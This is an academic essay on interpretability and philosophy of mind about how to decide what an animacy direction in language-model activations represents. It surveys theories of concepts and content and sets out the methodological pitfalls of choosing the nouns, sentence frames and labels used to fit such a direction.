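Conceptual role is the most useful of these standards for someone who can intervene on a model's activations, because it defines being part of a concept in terms of what depends on what, which interventions can test. The standard is only as good as the choice of inferences, though, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can get almost any answer. The table applies each theory to an animacy direction.

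| Theory | The direction is constitutive if | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | a low score rules an item out, whatever its other features | enough other features restore membership |
| Prototypes (Rosch) | the score affects how typical an item is and whether it belongs | typicality stays the same when the score changes |
| Conceptual spaces (Gärdenfors) | position on it helps to determine which things the model treats as alike | moving a noun along it leaves its nearest neighbours unchanged |
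| Conceptual role (Block) | inferences to and from the concept depend on it | most of those inferences survive its removal |
| Possession conditions (Peacocke) | the few required inferences depend on it | the required inferences survive, even if other abilities fail |
| Graded centrality | many other features of the concept depend on it | unrelated concepts suffer just as much from its removal |
| State-space semantics (Churchland) | it helps to fix the concept's position, and something independent makes it a dimension of animacy | it tracks another property, or the concept keeps its place without it |
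| Atomism (Fodor) | never for CAT; it could be the vehicle of ANIMATE if the same state recurs in every thought about animacy | the model uses unrelated states in different contexts |
| Inferentialism (Brandom) | never directly; it could help the model to follow the norms for "animate" | the model follows the norms equally well without it |

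## Deciding what a direction is about

Each row of that table is based on the assumption that the direction represents animacy. Separating "dog" and "teacher" from "hammer" and "storm" doesn't show this, because several properties divide those four words the same way. The direction could be about being alive or being a likely agent, meaning the sort of thing that acts on purpose. If the animate nouns in the sample all name people, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, it could be about being a person. Other nouns have only some of these properties.

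| Noun | Alive | Person | Likely agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | yes | yes | yes |
| dog | yes | no | yes |
| oak | yes | no | no |
| ghost | no | arguably | yes |
| company | no | no | yes |
| hammer | no | no | no |

The direction could also represent a property of words, such as being a noun that writers follow with "who". Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether language models represent real things or only the syntax and distribution of words.

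Scoring the nouns in the table would show which property the direction follows most closely, but not quite what the direction is about, because a representation can be wrong. If "oak" gets a low score, the direction may represent agents and correctly exclude oaks, or it may represent living things and wrongly exclude them. Choosing between these readings requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

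### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't be right because it can't account for mistakes, as Fodor showed in 1987. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate his argument with a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents dogs or horses in poor light, and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". The theory also can't explain why the state represents the dog and not the light reflected from the dog, which is just as much a cause.

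The animacy direction has the same problem. In a fable, a storm might sulk and plot revenge, and the score at "storm" might rise. Either the model has misclassified the storm, or the direction represents animate things and storms in fables. The causal chain is also longer than in perception. A dog affects a person, who writes about it, and the text becomes tokens that produce an activation. The score therefore correlates with dogs, with people's beliefs about dogs and with certain strings of letters. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* describes an image classifier that might distinguish animals from inanimate objects by fur, scales and feathers. A state that responds to fur would correlate with animals, but most people would say it was about fur. The animacy direction might similarly respond to nearby words such as "who" or "said".

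Fodor's own solution was that some correlations depend on others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this with the concept ZEBRA, which both zebras and cleverly painted mules can trigger. The mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras don't depend on the mules, so ZEBRA is about zebras. Likewise, a model trained on text without fables would presumably still give dogs a high score, but we would have no reason to expect a model trained without text about people or animals to give one to a sulking storm. This rules out storms as part of the content, but it is less helpful for choosing between living things and agents, since dogs are both and neither correlation obviously depends on the other.

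### Information and the learning period

Fred Dretske's theory starts from the idea that smoke carries information about fire. By his definition of 1981, a state carries the information that something is the case only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A high animacy score fails this test as long as fables exist. Later theorists require only that the state make the fact more probable, or they measure the information in bits:

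$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a noun's label before seeing the activation $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. Harding points out that a probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so the activations must carry at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss in information about the label. If half the nouns are animate, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about animacy.

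This quantity can't settle what the direction is about. If the same items in the sample are labelled as living things and as likely agents, the direction carries equal information about both labels, whatever the model does. Adding oaks and companies makes the two amounts differ, but both will usually stay above zero. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from the visual cortex. A cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. If carrying information about something is enough to represent it, the cell represents all three.

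Information also doesn't distinguish truth from error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, but, as Baker and colleagues observe, their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. One can do the same to a model by reflecting every activation across the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - 2\,(w^\top h + b)\,w$$

If $w$ has length one, every score changes sign. The step can be undone, so the activations carry exactly as much information about animacy as before, and a new probe would do as well as the old one. But if later layers use the direction, they will now treat teachers somewhat as they used to treat hammers. We would naturally say that the new activations misrepresent teachers, but a measure of information would not detect this.

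Dretske allowed for error by saying that a state represents what it carried information about during a learning period. After that period, a horse in poor light can trigger the dog state by mistake. The end of an animal's learning period is often hard to identify, while a model's training has a definite end. But training text contains fables from the beginning, so the learning period includes the cases Dretske needs to exclude. Models also usually have more than one learning period, since developers train them on general text and then tune them with a different objective.

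Wu (2026) objects in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that a system can learn to use an indicator only if it already has the machinery to respond to it, and that Dretske's account presupposes this machinery. This is a problem for explaining how representation begins, but it matters less to someone who already grants that the direction represents something and wants to know what it represents.

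### What training selected the direction for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, explain a state's content by its function, and its function by the history that led the system to have that state. A toad has visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and its ancestors survived partly because such states helped them catch flies. Neander concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects, because the toad's visual system evolved to respond to those. Millikan focuses on how the toad uses the states. Snapping helps the toad only if it catches food, so she concludes that the states represent food. If someone rolls an inedible pellet past the toad and it responds as it would to a fly, the toad is mistaken according to Millikan but not according to Neander.

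Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can take the place of evolution. Training keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce, so the function of a set of weights is its contribution to reducing that error. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, and they seem to be right, since in both cases the state exists because of what it did.

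On a view like Neander's, the animacy direction represents whatever the earlier layers learned to detect, which might be only that a noun appears near "who" or "said". On a view like Millikan's, it represents the condition that had to hold for the later layers to improve the prediction by using the score. The noun probably had to refer to an agent if those layers mainly used the score to predict "decided" and "refused", or to something alive if they mainly used it to predict "grew", "starved" and "died".

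A researcher could estimate this by removing the direction and measuring how much the loss increases in each kind of context $C$, weighted by how common such contexts are in the training text:

$$\text{contribution}_C = p_C \left( L_C^{\text{removed}} - L_C^{\text{original}} \right)$$

Suppose removing the direction raises the loss by 0.5 in contexts about growth and death, which make up 2 per cent of the text, and by 0.1 in contexts about deliberate action, which make up 20 per cent. Multiplying each increase by its share of the text gives 0.01 and 0.02, so the direction contributes more to predictions about action overall, although removing it damages individual predictions about growth and death more. These figures describe the model as it is now, but the theory is about what the direction did while training was forming it, so the researcher would also need copies of the model saved during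 training.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that is a problem for any theory on which a state's history determines what it is about. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Swampman, would talk and behave exactly as the person does, but none of his internal states has a history of selection or learning. On such a theory, his states are not about anything, which many people find impossible to believe.

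The equivalent for a language model would be a faulty disk that happened to fill with exactly the weights of Llama-3-8B. Every probe and every intervention would give the same results as in the trained model, yet the animacy direction would represent nothing. (An ordinary copy of the file is not like this, because it derives from the trained weights.)

Nicholas Shea replied in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. But as he dealt with his surroundings and learned from the results, his successful patterns of behaviour would become stable and his states would acquire content. This makes the conclusion easier to accept for Swampman than for the accidental model, whose weights would never change. That model could still adapt to examples in a prompt, but Harding notes that it isn't clear whether this counts as a stabilising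 process.

Real models have been trained, so Swampman is no reason to deny that their states have content. But if Millikan is right, researchers can't settle what a direction represents through experiments on the finished weights alone, because a model that had the same weights by accident would pass the same tests.

### The task that the direction helps to explain

Shea's own theory also relies on history, but it puts more weight on explaining what a system does successfully. A task function, in his terms, is a robust behaviour that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised. A component represents a property if it carries information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs the task function. The component must correlate with the property for a single underlying reason, not by coincidence. The information must also explain the success directly,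 not merely because the property correlates with another that explains it.

That last condition is the most useful one for the animacy direction. When the task is choosing between "who" and "which", a high score correlates with being alive, but English writers use "who" mainly for persons. They write "the oak which fell" and "the ghost who walked", although the oak is alive and the ghost isn't. So being a person explains the model's success, and being alive correlates with the score only because most persons are alive. If the task is deciding which things can die, being alive is the better explanation.

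So the same direction could represent different properties in different tasks. Landau and Keren suggest that it may make no sense to ask what a state represents without specifying a task. That may be acceptable for a single experiment, but it is awkward for a claim about concepts, because ANIMATE is supposed to be the same concept when a model chooses a pronoun and when it infers that something can be hungry. A researcher who wants to connect the direction with that concept should look for one property that explains success in both tasks.

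### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between places. Structural theories of content apply the same idea to a network's internal states.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 for this kind of structure in 2022. They gave it sixty pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes from a limited part of the spectrum, then asked it about other colours. According to *Representation in large language models*, the correct answer was among the model's three most probable ones 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers shuffled the pairs. When they rotated the colour space, so that each name had the wrong code but the distances between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent. It could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have used the relations between colours.

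The rotated condition also shows the main weakness of structural theories. The same relations fit both the real colours and the rotated ones, and only the examples in the prompt determined which colour each name stood for. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of properties can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which set a state represents.

The weakness is worse for a single direction, because a score only puts things in order. If the direction orders nouns as stone, oak, worm, dog, teacher, that order matches degree of sentience fairly well, but it also matches similarity to humans and probably how often each noun is the subject of "wanted". Relations to other directions would provide more evidence. For example, the animacy direction might be related to directions for growth, hunger and speech in the way that being alive, but not being an agent, is related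 to those properties.

Matches can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with the size of a model. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had reported between models disappeared.

### Harding's criteria and the possibility of error

Harding uses what these theories have in common to develop tests for her three criteria: information, use and possible misrepresentation. She offers the criteria for supporters of different theories to adapt and build on, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

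The test for information is whether a probe succeeds on new inputs. The test for use is harder to carry out, because nobody knows how the later layers extract information from an activation. Harding therefore uses probes as substitutes for those layers. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain and barely affect probes for other properties. It must also reduce the model's performance in the expected way. In one of her examples, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing information about number should make the two about equally likely. If the model shifts to "was" instead, the intervention has removed something else. Similarly, removing information about animacy should make a model uncertain between "the teacher who" and "the teacher which", but shouldn't make it more likely to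 treat "teacher" as plural.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The intervention $a$ must move every plausible probe $g$ closer to the true label $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big)$$

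$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2 before the intervention and 0.9 after it, the distance from a target distribution that gives "noun" a probability of 1 falls from 2.32 to 0.15 bits. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, and probes for other properties have barely changed, the original activation misrepresented the word.

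A model could make an animacy error in a story that mentions a mouse on a desk and then makes clear that the mouse is hungry. The animacy score might still be low at the second occurrence of "mouse", and the model might continue with a remark about the battery. If raising the score makes the model write about cheese instead, the activation had misrepresented the mouse as inanimate. This error is different from having no information about animacy in the activations, which would leave nothing to correct. A high score for a talking teapot in a fairy tale may be correct for the story.

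The test requires a true label, so it seems to assume that we already know what the direction represents. A low score for "coral" is an error if the direction represents living things, but not if it represents agents. We can therefore treat each candidate as a hypothesis about which scores are wrong. If correcting the scores for coral, oaks and moss fixes the model's mistakes about what can die, that is evidence that the direction represents being alive. If it fixes nothing, but lowering the scores for sleeping or unconscious people stops the model from describing them as acting on purpose, being an agent is the better candidate. This comparison would be more informative than another accuracy figure, but nobody seems to have run it.

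*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding, like Shea, supports the criterion because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. The paper objects that the same representation can lead to either. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well if they stay on the highways. The paper also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation, although nobody can know something false.

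These examples show that accuracy doesn't explain success without an account of how the system uses the representation, but they don't establish that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents those streets even if the driver never notices. The point about knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because a person who knows that it is raining has a belief that could have been false.

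The paper instead proposes four conditions: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions rule out some unwanted contents. A map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink. They don't help decide whether a direction is about being alive or being an agent, because a model's behaviour is related to both. The paper deliberately leaves open what models represent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also omits the criterion that error must be possible, on the ground that it is redundant for studying beliefs. It isn't redundant for animacy, because without the possibility of error we couldn't distinguish a direction that is about living things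 but wrong about coral from a direction about something else.

### Twin Earth, tigers and gold

Harding defines representation relative to a task that the researcher chooses, so she can leave open whether a model's states refer to anything beyond text. That question is hard to avoid with concepts such as WATER. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts and experiences when they said "water" (ignoring the water in their bodies), yet Putnam argued that the first was referring to H₂O and the second to XYZ. His conclusion, known as externalism, is that what goes on inside a speaker does not determine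 what the word refers to.

What a word refers to can also depend on other people. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on speakers who could tell the difference.

Kripke reached similar conclusions in the lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but had the internal structure of a reptile would not be a tiger. Gold would still be gold if its yellow color turned out to be an optical illusion, and fool's gold isn't gold even though it looks like it. For Kripke, words like "tiger" and "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the original samples, and speakers pass this reference on to one another.

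The Twin Earth argument applies to language models. Suppose engineers train one model on everything written on Earth before 1750 and another on everything written on Twin Earth. The texts are the same letter for letter, so with the same starting weights and settings the two models will be identical, including every direction in them. If the models refer to anything with "water", the first refers to H₂O and the second to XYZ. So no direction is sufficient for the concept WATER, and neither is the whole set of weights.

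A direction could still be part of how a model handles the concept. It might support the conclusions that water is wet, that people drink it and that it puts out fires, which both models would draw. Some philosophers accept a two-factor theory, in which a concept has an internal role as well as a reference that depends on the world. Harding notes that Pavlick favours such a theory for language models and relies on causal connections for reference. On this view, a direction can be constitutive of the concept's internal role, and an intervention can test whether it is, but experiments on activations can't test the concept's reference.

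How far externalism extends to an animacy direction depends on whether the direction is about being alive or being an agent. Being alive may have an underlying nature, like being gold, and people leave it to biologists to decide whether viruses are alive. Being an agent seems different, because a creature on Twin Earth with XYZ in its veins would act on purpose just as a dog does. But in 1979 Tyler Burge argued that deference matters even for words that don't name natural kinds. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. If a model's concept of an agent depends on a community of speakers in the same way, it isn't wholly internal either. The students' divided answers about Tibby the robot cat also showed that ordinary usage is less uniform than externalists suggest.

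### Do models trained on text refer to things?

Externalism raises a further doubt, because a model trained on text has never encountered water or dogs. Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 for older systems that manipulate symbols by rules. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up one string of characters after another and never learn what any of them stood for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether models that compute with vectors are in the same position.

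Their answer begins by separating reference from other things called grounding, such as links between a word and sensory states, other words or entries in a database. Each of these links connects one representation to another, which leaves open what any of them refers to. In a thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of stroking. But it would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has, since it too only predicts data that people produced. If that is right, adding images or sound does not by itself make a model refer.

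Coelho Mollo and Millière think reference comes from the combination of causal and historical relations that theories of content already require. The causal part is that dogs cause people to write about dogs, so text carries information about dogs. For the historical part, they rely mainly on tuning with human feedback. Raters can prefer an answer because it is true, not only because it is likely text. A state that tracks which things are alive could then survive training because it tracks this. Havlík says that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models refer in limited domains without such feedback.

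Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the causal part, arguing that a causal chain can pass through writers and that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. For example, a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both. They add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They take no firm position on whether Bender and Koller's octopus could represent something it knows only from messages.

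The case against reference is strongest for models trained without human feedback. Next-word training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. In text from a time when naturalists took coral for a plant, "plant" would have been the right prediction, so a state that tracked what corals are would have predicted that text less well than one that tracked what people said about them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, as when understanding physics helps to predict a physics textbook. This is plausible where writers are mostly right. Some of their evidence comes from the Othello model, whose world is a board that the moves fully determine. They concede that the rules of such a game are essentially a kind of language, so the model's success is weak evidence that a language model's states refer to animals.

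Wu sets a higher standard, by which a state misrepresents only if the error counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgement. In next-word training, the only error that counts as a failure is a poor prediction of the next word. Havlík objects that reference achieves little if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, it doesn't show that a model understands language. This objection matters for claims about understanding, but a direction could be about living things even in a model that understands nothing.

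A model's words might also refer by deference to other speakers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that language models can belong to the right sort of linguistic community for their words to refer as other speakers' words do. A model's "elm" could then refer to elms, as Putnam's did, and its "water" to H₂O, because the people who wrote its training text lived on Earth. The usual objection is that deferring requires an intention to use a word as others use it. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must have such an intention, and Bender and Koller deny that language models have communicative intentions.

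Even if the argument from deference succeeds, it applies only to words in the model's output. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the meaning of an output is separate from the content of an internal state. Someone with a rich mental life could read a French sentence aloud without knowing French, and whether they had said anything meaningful would be an open question. Similarly, the word "dog" in a model's answer could refer to dogs even if the animacy direction represented only a pattern in how people use nouns.

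Researchers can investigate the direction without resolving this dispute. As Harding observes, knowing that models can represent the world would not tell us which features of it they represent. If the sceptics are right, "alive" becomes "described by writers as alive" and "agent" becomes "described by writers as acting on purpose", but oaks, ghosts and companies separate these two properties as well as they separate the original two.

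## Choosing the examples and fitting the direction

Oaks, ghosts and companies can help show what a direction represents only if a researcher includes them among the examples. For a given model and layer, the nouns, the sentences around them and the labels determine the direction. Any difference between the two classes can become part of it, and animate and inanimate examples differ in many ways.

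### What goes with animacy in text

English nouns have no ending that marks them as animate. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) points out that animacy shows mainly in the verbs and adjectives a noun can take, since only animate things walk or think. A model trained on text has to learn about animacy from these patterns, and a probe can learn the patterns instead of animacy.

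Animate nouns also tend to be subjects. In *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022), people had to identify which of two nouns was the subject of a verb. In both English and Russian, they did best when the subject was animate and the object inanimate, and worst when this was reversed. Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, found a similar association inside an early multilingual model. They trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects in 24 languages, using 1,012 nouns of each kind per language. The labels didn't include animacy, but the classifiers' decisions correlated strongly with it. Conversely, an animacy probe trained on ordinary sentences could detect subjects instead of animacy.

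Pronouns are another cue to animacy. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at "teacher" can't reflect a "who" or "she" that comes later, but it can encode that "who" is likely to come next. Personhood and agency also correlate with animacy, and word frequency can too, if the animate nouns are common words like "man" and the inanimate ones are rarer words like "trowel".

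A simple model shows how these properties enter the direction. Suppose each property $k$ has its own direction $u_k$ in the activations, and a noun $x$ has that property to degree $f_k(x)$, so that $h(x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\,u_k$ plus noise. The difference of class means is then approximately

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \sum_k \left(\bar f_k^{\,+} - \bar f_k^{\,-}\right) u_k$$

where $\bar f_k^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_k^{\,-}$ are the averages of property $k$ in the animate and inanimate classes. A property drops out only if its average is the same in both classes. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces the noise but leaves the imbalance as it was.

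### The animacy hierarchy

Linguists usually treat animacy as a scale rather than a yes-or-no property. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* cites a version by Gregorio and colleagues with five steps: humans, imaginary beings, animals, plants and bacteria, and inanimate things. Languages divide the scale in different places. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, gives the example of Gudandji, an Australian dialect whose plural marking distinguishes humans, other animate things and inanimate things. Turkish speakers find an optional marker on a verb's object more acceptable with nouns for humans than with nouns for animals or inanimate things. English has milder effects, such as a preference for "John's book" over "the book of John".

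Grammar can make even finer distinctions at the top of the scale. The linguist Greville Corbett puts the speaker first, followed by the person addressed, third persons, relatives, other humans, animals and inanimate things. Empathy also matters, and Hanna and colleagues note that a speaker may treat their own dog as more animate than one they don't know.

A teacher ranks above a dog on the grammatical animacy scale, but slightly below it when people rate how animate things are. Li describes an experiment in which 126 students rated 72 nouns on a 100-point scale. "Dog", "squirrel", "baby" and "mother" all averaged above 95, but "teacher" and "queen" scored around 90, about the same as "worm" and "fly". In a larger survey, with 1,500 people and 1,200 nouns, mammals and birds scored higher than humans for being alive and being likely to move.

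A binary animacy label has to divide the scale somewhere, and researchers divide it in different places. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares words for persons with words for events, substances and artefacts. Hanna and colleagues compare humans with objects, because the strong contrast should make effects easier to measure. Li compares animals with objects. All three call the contrast animacy, but the directions fitted to them may not match.

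### Four nouns in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has two properties, being animate and looking human, each scored 1 or −1. A teacher is (1, 1), a hammer (−1, −1), a dog (1, −1) and a doll (−1, 1). If a researcher fits the direction on "teacher" and "hammer" alone, the difference of means is

$$(1,1) - (-1,-1) = (2,2)$$

This direction points equally towards both properties, so steering along it would change both at once. The dog's score is proportional to $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times 2 = 0$, and the doll's score is also 0. Training a logistic probe from zero weights would give the same direction, because the two nouns contain no information that could separate the properties.

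With all four nouns, the animate mean is (1, 0) and the inanimate mean is (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0), which isolates animacy, so the dog now scores as high as the teacher and the doll as low as the hammer.

Real samples usually fall between these cases. Suppose 90 per cent of the animate examples are like the teacher and 10 per cent like the dog, while 90 per cent of the inanimate examples are like the hammer and 10 per cent like the doll. The class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), and their difference is (2, 1.6). The table gives the scores after scaling each direction to length one.

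| Noun | Teacher and hammer only | Sample with 90 per cent typical cases | All four equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| doll | 0 | −0.16 | −1 |
| hammer | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1 |

In the middle column, every noun is on the correct side of zero, so the classifier is 100 per cent accurate even though its direction is 39° away from the animacy axis. This misalignment is visible in the scores, where the dog is much closer to the doll than to the teacher, but not in the accuracy.

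Separating more properties takes more kinds of noun. Two properties give four combinations, three give eight and five give 32, but some combinations have almost no nouns. Every person is an agent of some sort, for instance, so the example uses a doll, which only looks human. A researcher who can't find nouns for a combination can't separate those properties by choosing nouns, and should say so when naming the direction.

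### The wording around the examples

The sentence around a noun also contributes to its activation. The best evidence of how much wording can matter comes from a different concept, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for this recognition by taking the difference between the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings of each kind around the same task text and paired each test framing with each ordinary one, which gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models.

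Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Only 27 per cent of the variance among the directions was common to all the framings. When Noël changed only the framing for ordinary use, the correlation between model size and the probe's score across four models of one family went from 0.94 to −0.82.

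The effect may be smaller for animacy, because an animacy study can put "teacher" and "hammer" into the same sentence, whereas Noël's framings were themselves the contrast between the classes. But "I saw the ___" and "The ___ decided to" would still draw on different parts of what a model has learned about a noun. Noël's figures show that a direction can be almost perfectly stable across items and still depend mostly on the wording, so testing stability by splitting the items in half would be misleading. A better test would be to fit the direction separately with several sentence frames and report the cosines between the results.

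### Objects that come alive in stories

Nouns like "dog" and "hammer" have a usual animacy, so a model could do well by storing one value for each word. Hanna and colleagues distinguish this type-level animacy from token-level animacy, which belongs to a particular thing in a particular text. For example, "rock" is inanimate at the type level, but a rock that falls in love in a story is animate at the token level.

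Hanna and colleagues first tested GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models on ordinary animacy, using 2,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork", and an unacceptable one, such as "That book had cleaned a fork". On active sentences, the models gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability more than 80 per cent of the time, and some did better than people. On passive sentences, they did so about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for people. Hanna and colleagues caution that a model could do this by associating words with other words.

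The harder tests used stories in which an object behaves like a person. One begins with a nurse talking to an oar that has been in a boating accident. Hanna and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, and compared it with the N400, a brain response that rises when people meet a word that doesn't fit. Across 60 stories, the models' surprisal was very high at the object's first mention and much lower at the third and fifth. By the third mention, people's responses to the oar were indistinguishable from their responses to a sailor in the same story, but a difference remained in all but the largest models.

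Copying could explain that result, since models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared. A second set of 60 stories therefore ended with an adjective. After a story about a diamond that sings and eats erasers, models gave "the diamond was quite foolish" a higher probability than "the diamond was quite valuable". Without the story, "valuable" was more likely. In 120 further stories, models gave the second verb that implied a living subject a higher probability than the first, although the two verbs were different.

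The last experiment reduced the story to one verb. Hanna and colleagues built 10,000 openings such as "The chair spoke and began to" and compared each model's next-word predictions with its predictions after "The chair began to" and after the same words about a human. The extra verb moved the predictions towards the human version in every model, though not always far. "The kilt commented and started to" led to "walk", but "The telephone sighed and began to" led to "ring".

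These results date from 2023 and come from models that are now old. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) repeated the main experiments on seven chat models, including GPT-4. Some of these models' probabilities aren't available, so Ranaldi and colleagues asked for a surprise rating from 0 to 30 instead. The ratings followed the same pattern as the surprisals, and again only the largest models adapted as fully as people. A rating is weaker evidence than a probability, because a model may rate a talking pie as surprising, as people would, without assigning it a low probability. Hanna and colleagues had also said that behaviour alone couldn't reveal a mechanism, and by 2026 researchers were tracing the components responsible, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*.

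Even an established benchmark can have problematic labels. Ranaldi and colleagues print one item that labels "Galileo is concealed by the woman" acceptable and "Galileo is concealed by the horse" a violation of animacy. Horses are alive and act on purpose, so this item rewards a preference for people. A direction fitted on labels like these would group "horse" with inanimate things like "hammer", and the benchmark would score that as correct.

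Stories with objects as characters let researchers hold the noun constant when fitting an animacy direction. The examples could include "diamond" as a character and "diamond" in a jeweller's window, so that the word alone doesn't predict the label. But if every animate diamond is in a fairy tale, the direction could represent fairy tales instead of animacy. The sample also needs ordinary diamonds inside fairy tales, and people and dogs outside them.

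### Animals, humans and the choice of poles

Li fitted an animacy direction in BERT and GPT-2, two older models with 12 layers each. Li started with three lists of 50 common nouns, one each for animals, humans and objects, and averaged each word's activations over up to 30 sentences. Li then subtracted the average for objects from the average for animals to get the direction. In every layer of BERT, animals scored highest, then humans, then objects. GPT-2 gave the same order in every layer except the last, though the gap between animals and humans was statistically significant in only four layers.

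Li concludes that the direction captures animacy as people perceive it, because people also rate animals at least as high as humans. This conclusion is too strong, because the direction was fitted with nouns for animals at one end and no nouns for humans. Suppose dogs and teachers are equally animate, but "dog" also has an association that only animal words have, such as with fur and farms. With coordinates (animate, animal-related), "dog" is (1, 1), "teacher" is (1, 0) and "hammer" is (−1, 0). The direction from "hammer" to "dog" is then (2, 1). Before scaling, "dog" scores 3 along it, "teacher" 2 and "hammer" −2, so "dog" scores higher than "teacher" even though dogs and teachers are equally animate.

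The agreement with people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit guarantees that animals will score above objects on average. Only the position of humans, who could score above both, between them or below both, was left open. Li compared the order of whole categories and left the correlation with ratings of individual words to future work. The conclusion would be much more convincing if animals still ranked above objects after a simple check, fitting the direction again with humans in place of animals.

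Li's results do support the claim that the direction covers more than animals. In BERT, humans scored significantly higher than objects in every layer, although Li used no nouns for humans to define the direction. Scores for individual words suggest other influences. In GPT-2, "I" scored higher than any other word from layer 3 to layer 11, and subject pronouns ("he", "they") consistently scored higher than other pronouns. "Pond" scored higher than "ponds", but "stars" scored higher than "star". Li did not control for the words' grammatical roles, so the direction may partly reflect whether a word is a subject.

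### Crossing animacy with grammatical role

Animacy and grammatical role can be separated by varying them independently. *Beyond Binary Animacy* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2025) did this for relative clauses, both passive ("the man who's being punched by the woman") and active ("the man that the woman is punching"). The noun the clause describes could be animate or inanimate, and so could the thing doing the action. Earlier studies of people had mostly tested two of these four combinations.

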